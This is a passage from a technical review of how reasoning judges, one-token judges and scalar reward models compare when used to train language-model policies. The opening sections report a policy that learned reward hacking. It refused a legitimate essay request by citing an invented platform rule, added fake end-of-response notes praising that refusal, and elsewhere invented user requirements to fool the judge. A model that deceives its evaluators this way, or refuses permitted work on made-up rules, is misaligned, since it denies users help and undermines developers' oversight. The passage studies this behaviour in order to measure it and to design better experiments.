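Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had learned to deceive judges. In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy replies that platform rules forbid it to write essays. It then adds a false end-of-response line, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that bans exactly what the user asked for.

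In its reasoning, the reference judge treats the invented policy as real and concludes that the refusal is right. It gives the answer a 9, despite instructions to check for answers written to get a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked. They found the same strategy in every one of more than 100 answers they inspected.

The trick also works on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard v2, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. It scored only 39.1 percent on the hard prompts section. The other two policies didn't reach the same level on the benchmark.

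A pairwise reasoning judge led to an even more effective strategy. The policy trained with it scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, where o3 scores 86.8. Its answers add made-up requirements to the user's request and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tends to believe that the user asked for these things and marks down the other answer for leaving them out. (Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one, so Liu and colleagues ran only a small test.)

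These policies are also reward hacking, although the reference judge's scores don't show it. The reasoning judges probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so responses that exploit those weaknesses score well with both. This may be worse for a developer than an obvious collapse. A developer who monitored a run with a strong second judge would notice the one-token judge failing and stop, but would see what looked like steady progress with the reasoning judge.

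The results also cast doubt on other evidence, because many papers measure policies by their win rates on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the winner. A policy can score high on these benchmarks without cheating, but developers should read some of its answers before they trust the score.

### Reference judges in the same format as the winners

Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that doesn't reason, and one-token judges did better than reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that does reason, and reasoning judges did better. In both studies, the better judges were the same kind as the reference judge, but with only two studies this could be a coincidence. If each kind were equally likely to do better, both studies would match in this way a quarter of the time.

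Still, there is a plausible reason for it. Judges that work in the same way may make the same mistakes, and a reference judge won't lower a policy's score for exploiting a mistake that it makes too. Raychev and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from when the policy's stories become unlike anything in the training data. One-token judges may then agree with a one-token reference judge for reasons unrelated to quality.

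A shared format can't be the whole explanation, though. The reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained only with GRPO had the same format as the reference judge, but the policies trained against them still failed. In the story experiment, the 235-billion-parameter model gave its verdicts without reasoning, as the one-token judges did, but it didn't clearly favor the policies trained against them. Resembling the reference judge more closely in training method or reasoning seems to matter more than sharing its format.

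The two studies also conflict less than their main results suggest. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were trained only with GRPO, and reasoning judges trained that way did poorly in both studies. Raychev and colleagues chose GRPO because a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right on only 64.7 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 83.2 percent for GRPO. The results do conflict for one-token judges, whose policies held up fairly well with stories but collapsed with general instructions. The length of the runs may explain some of this, since the story runs stopped after about 460 steps and the others continued for up to 1,200. The studies also used different tasks and training algorithms.

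### Better rewards from the same judgments

The way a developer turns verdicts into rewards can matter more than the number of verdicts. Wang and colleagues, who ran the eight-judge deployment described earlier, argue that rewarding an answer by its probability of beating a reference answer discards much of the information a reasoning judge produces. After a judge has reasoned, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so two answers that both beat the reference get almost the same reward, even if one is much better. In a related test with a pointwise judge, only 11.7 percent of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

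Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) counts an answer's wins against several opponents, which are either the other answers in its group or a fixed set of anchor answers. If one answer beats seven of eight anchors and another beats five, their rewards differ even when the judge is certain of every verdict.

Comparisons within the group can contradict each other. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair, and A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each answer then has one win, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. RRC accepts the clearest results first. It ranks A above B and B above C, which puts A above C, so it drops the contradictory 5-to-3 result. The rewards for A, B and C are then proportional to 2, 1 and 0. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval score by 0.6 points with 3-billion-parameter judges and by 1.9 with 8-billion-parameter ones.

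The next table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before it answers, trained with reward models of the same size. GPT-5 judged the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. MMLU-Redux (a knowledge test) and MATH have known answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
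| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability, reasoning judge | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Probability, one-token judge | 35.1 | 8.0 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

When the rewards are probabilities, the reasoning judge has no clear advantage. The one-token judge trained a better policy on three of these four benchmarks, and the scalar model did better on both tests with known answers. The reasoning judge clearly beats the scalar model only when the rewards come from win counts. The gain on MATH is especially useful evidence because answers there are checked against known ones, so a policy can't raise its score by being persuasive.

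Win counts require more judgments, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra compute alone could explain the gain. Using 3-billion-parameter judges, they gave the probability method as many judgments as RRC uses and combined them by majority vote or averaging.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no extra judgments | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
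| Probability, majority vote | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Probability, averaged | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

Majority voting added 0.4 to 1.9 points, and averaging lowered two of the scores. Win counts did better on every benchmark with the same number of judgments, though by only two to six problems out of 500 on MATH. Extra judge compute alone therefore did not match the gains from win counts. Win counts may do better because they use a variety of opponents, while repeating a comparison with the same reference answer adds little information once the verdict is certain.

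The comparison matches only the number of judgments and leaves out scalar models, which can't use repeated judgments in the same way. It therefore doesn't show what a larger scalar model could do with the same FLOPs. Wang and colleagues also trained their judges on human-written explanations that the scalar models didn't see. They didn't combine win counts with a one-token judge. With probability rewards, the one-token judge did as well as the reasoning judge, so that combination might keep much of the gain with a small fraction of the GPU time.

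### A small gain in product search

A test at the Chinese shopping site Taobao found a much smaller benefit. *SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to decide how well a product fits a search query. The policy reasons in five steps, from interpreting the query to giving a final grade. Human labels cover the final grade and some of the steps. A reward model with 13 billion parameters checks the steps that have no label, such as the interpretation of the query, and writes a justification before calling a step correct or incorrect.

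In an appendix, Jiao and colleagues compare this judge with a scalar reward model. They measure macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each grade and averages over the grades. Ordinary GRPO scored 77.04, adding a scalar reward model raised this to 77.31, and adding the generative judge raised it to 77.66.

The policy trained with the judge scored 0.35 points higher than the one trained with the scalar model. This difference could be noise, because a score near 77 percent on a test set of about 13,000 examples has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that, since both policies answered the same examples. The full method takes about 1.5 times as much training compute as the standard baselines. A small gain isn't surprising here, because human labels already provide most of the reward and either reward model can add only a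 little.

Other recent papers report that reasoning helps. *PaTaRM* (2025) trains a generative judge, and policies trained with that judge followed instructions better than those trained with a Skywork scalar model, even though the judge's own training didn't include that task. On reasoning tasks, the gains were especially large for a policy with 0.6 billion parameters. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* claims that its method produces better policies than scalar, generative or mixed reward models do. In both papers, the developers of a new method compare it with older ones. In the routing experiment described earlier, sending up to 18 percent of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 added less than two points on Arena-Hard.

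### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

An experiment testing whether reasoning itself trains better policies would have to start a reasoning judge and a one-token judge from the same base model and train them on the same labels with the same method. If the reasoning judge learns from a stronger model's reasoning, the one-token judge should get an equivalent benefit, for example by learning from that reasoning through a second output head, as in the distillation method described earlier. The experiment should also include a scalar model trained on the same pairs.

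The judges would then need equal compute, measured in a stated unit. If the unit is FLOPs, a 14-billion-parameter one-token judge would use as much compute as an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that writes three quarters as many tokens as it reads. If the unit is GPU time, the one-token judge could be larger still, or the developer could use the difference for more answers per prompt. The policy, the prompts, the training algorithm, the number of steps and the rule for turning verdicts into rewards would stay the same. The rule needs to be fixed because RRC's results show how much it can affect the outcome.

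People should rate the final policies, because they would notice a needless refusal or an invented requirement. About 800 comparisons between two policies would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent. With 80 comparisons, the true rate would have to be about 66 percent for the same chance of detection. Tasks with known answers would provide a second measure, one that a policy can't raise by pleasing a judge. The researchers should also decide in advance which snapshot to rate. Using the reference judge to pick each run's peak, as in the story experiment, hides how quickly a policy declines afterward, and a developer without a reference judge couldn't find the peak.

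Each kind of judge would need several runs, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance. At the scale used by Liu and colleagues, a run with a reasoning judge takes about 7,700 GPU-hours in total, so three runs for each of three reward models would take up to 69,000 GPU-hours.

A first step that needs much less compute would be to have other judges rate the answers the policies have already written. A reasoning judge could compare the stories from the one-token experiment, and a one-token judge could score the answers to general instructions. Comparing the best snapshots on 1,000 prompts in each of the eight story combinations would take 8,000 judgments, about as many as four training steps with the circular scheme. If the winners changed with the format of the reference judge, neither study's ranking would be a sound reason to choose one kind of judge over the other.
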